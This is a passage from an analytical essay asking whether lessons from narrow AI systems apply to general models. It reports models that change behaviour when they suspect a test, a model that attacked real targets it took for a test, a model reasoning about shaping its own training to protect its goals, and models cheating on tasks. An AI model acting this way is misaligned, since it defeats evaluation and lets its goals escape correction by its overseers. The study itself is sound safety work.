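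A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In peralice's experiment, a model that was told it was in a test cheated less. In the UK AISI incident, a model attacked its targets after deciding they were part of a test. Test results can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, particularly because the claim of a simulation has already been false in a case involving real people.

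A model might also try to influence its own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, describe transcripts in which the model did something like this. Without prompting, it occasionally reasoned that acting badly now could make later versions more likely to act badly, and took this into account. It seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them, behaving well in training so that training does not change them. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models had already learned to think about how to earn rewards.

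This is one of the abilities that Bostrom's treacherous turn requires and that no narrow system has had. It isn't the turn itself, because nobody caught the model hiding a bad goal. The discovery is also somewhat reassuring, because it is the kind of early sign that gradual progress should produce and because the model wrote out its reasoning where two researchers could read it. That reassurance depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning, which UK AISI and Lindsey have begun to doubt.

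None of this means that current models are secretly hostile. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) thought that most language models of the time were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. Both opinions can be reasonable if present behavior is a weak guide to future behavior. Peralice found something similar on a smaller scale. Across a set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next-best model in about 30%. The newer model probably behaves better, but its record is also harder to interpret.

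A good track record justifies trust in a narrow system doing a fixed job, but it gives much less support for trusting a general model that can recognize a test. A general model's record on a particular task is still a fair guide to how it will do that task next week, if its tools stay the same and it shows no sign of treating real work differently from a test. But the record is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do with new powers, which is the question that matters for advanced AI.

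### Resemblances chosen afterwards

| Lesson from narrow systems | Does it hold for general models? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training for approval corrupts the result | Yes, probably more strongly | The model can write a different message for each user |
| People rely too much on automation | Probably | Errors are harder to see, even for someone paying attention |
| Systems fail outside their training conditions | Only in part | Ability carries over much better than good conduct does |
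| A good record justifies trust | Much less | The model may recognize the test |

A table like this is easier to write in 2026 than it would have been in 2019. Narrow systems have failed in a great many ways, so almost anything a general model does wrong will resemble one of them. Suppose someone has collected 20 lessons from narrow systems, and each has a 15% chance of seeming to fit a new failure by luck alone. If the lessons are independent, the chance that at least one will fit is

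1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

Finding a narrow system that matches a general model's behavior after the event is hardly evidence. If OpenAI's model had become rude instead of flattering, somebody could have pointed to Twitter, where anger gets clicks, as the precedent.

Predictions made in advance are stronger evidence, and the few available have a mixed record. Williams and colleagues expected training on user feedback to produce sycophancy and worse, and within months a version of this happened to one of the world's most widely used AI products. The expectation from work on recommenders that long horizons would be the main source of trouble has so far held up less well. Of the lessons Cummings carried over from driverless cars in 2023, those about how organizations use AI have held up better than the one about what language models can't do.

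The lessons that have held up best for general models describe what people and companies do, such as rewarding whatever users like or trusting a machine that has usually been right. Lessons about what the technology can't do have held up worst. This pattern could only be seen in hindsight, and it rests on a handful of cases, so it too deserves suspicion until it has predicted something.

A company that is about to train an assistant on long-term satisfaction could test whether the lesson of the recommender simulation holds. The simulation implies that users' tastes will move further from where they started than under short-term training, and that tests without user histories will miss this change. The company could write down both predictions before training, randomly assign users to an assistant trained on long-term or short-term satisfaction, and compare the groups after six months. The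 results could show either prediction to be wrong.
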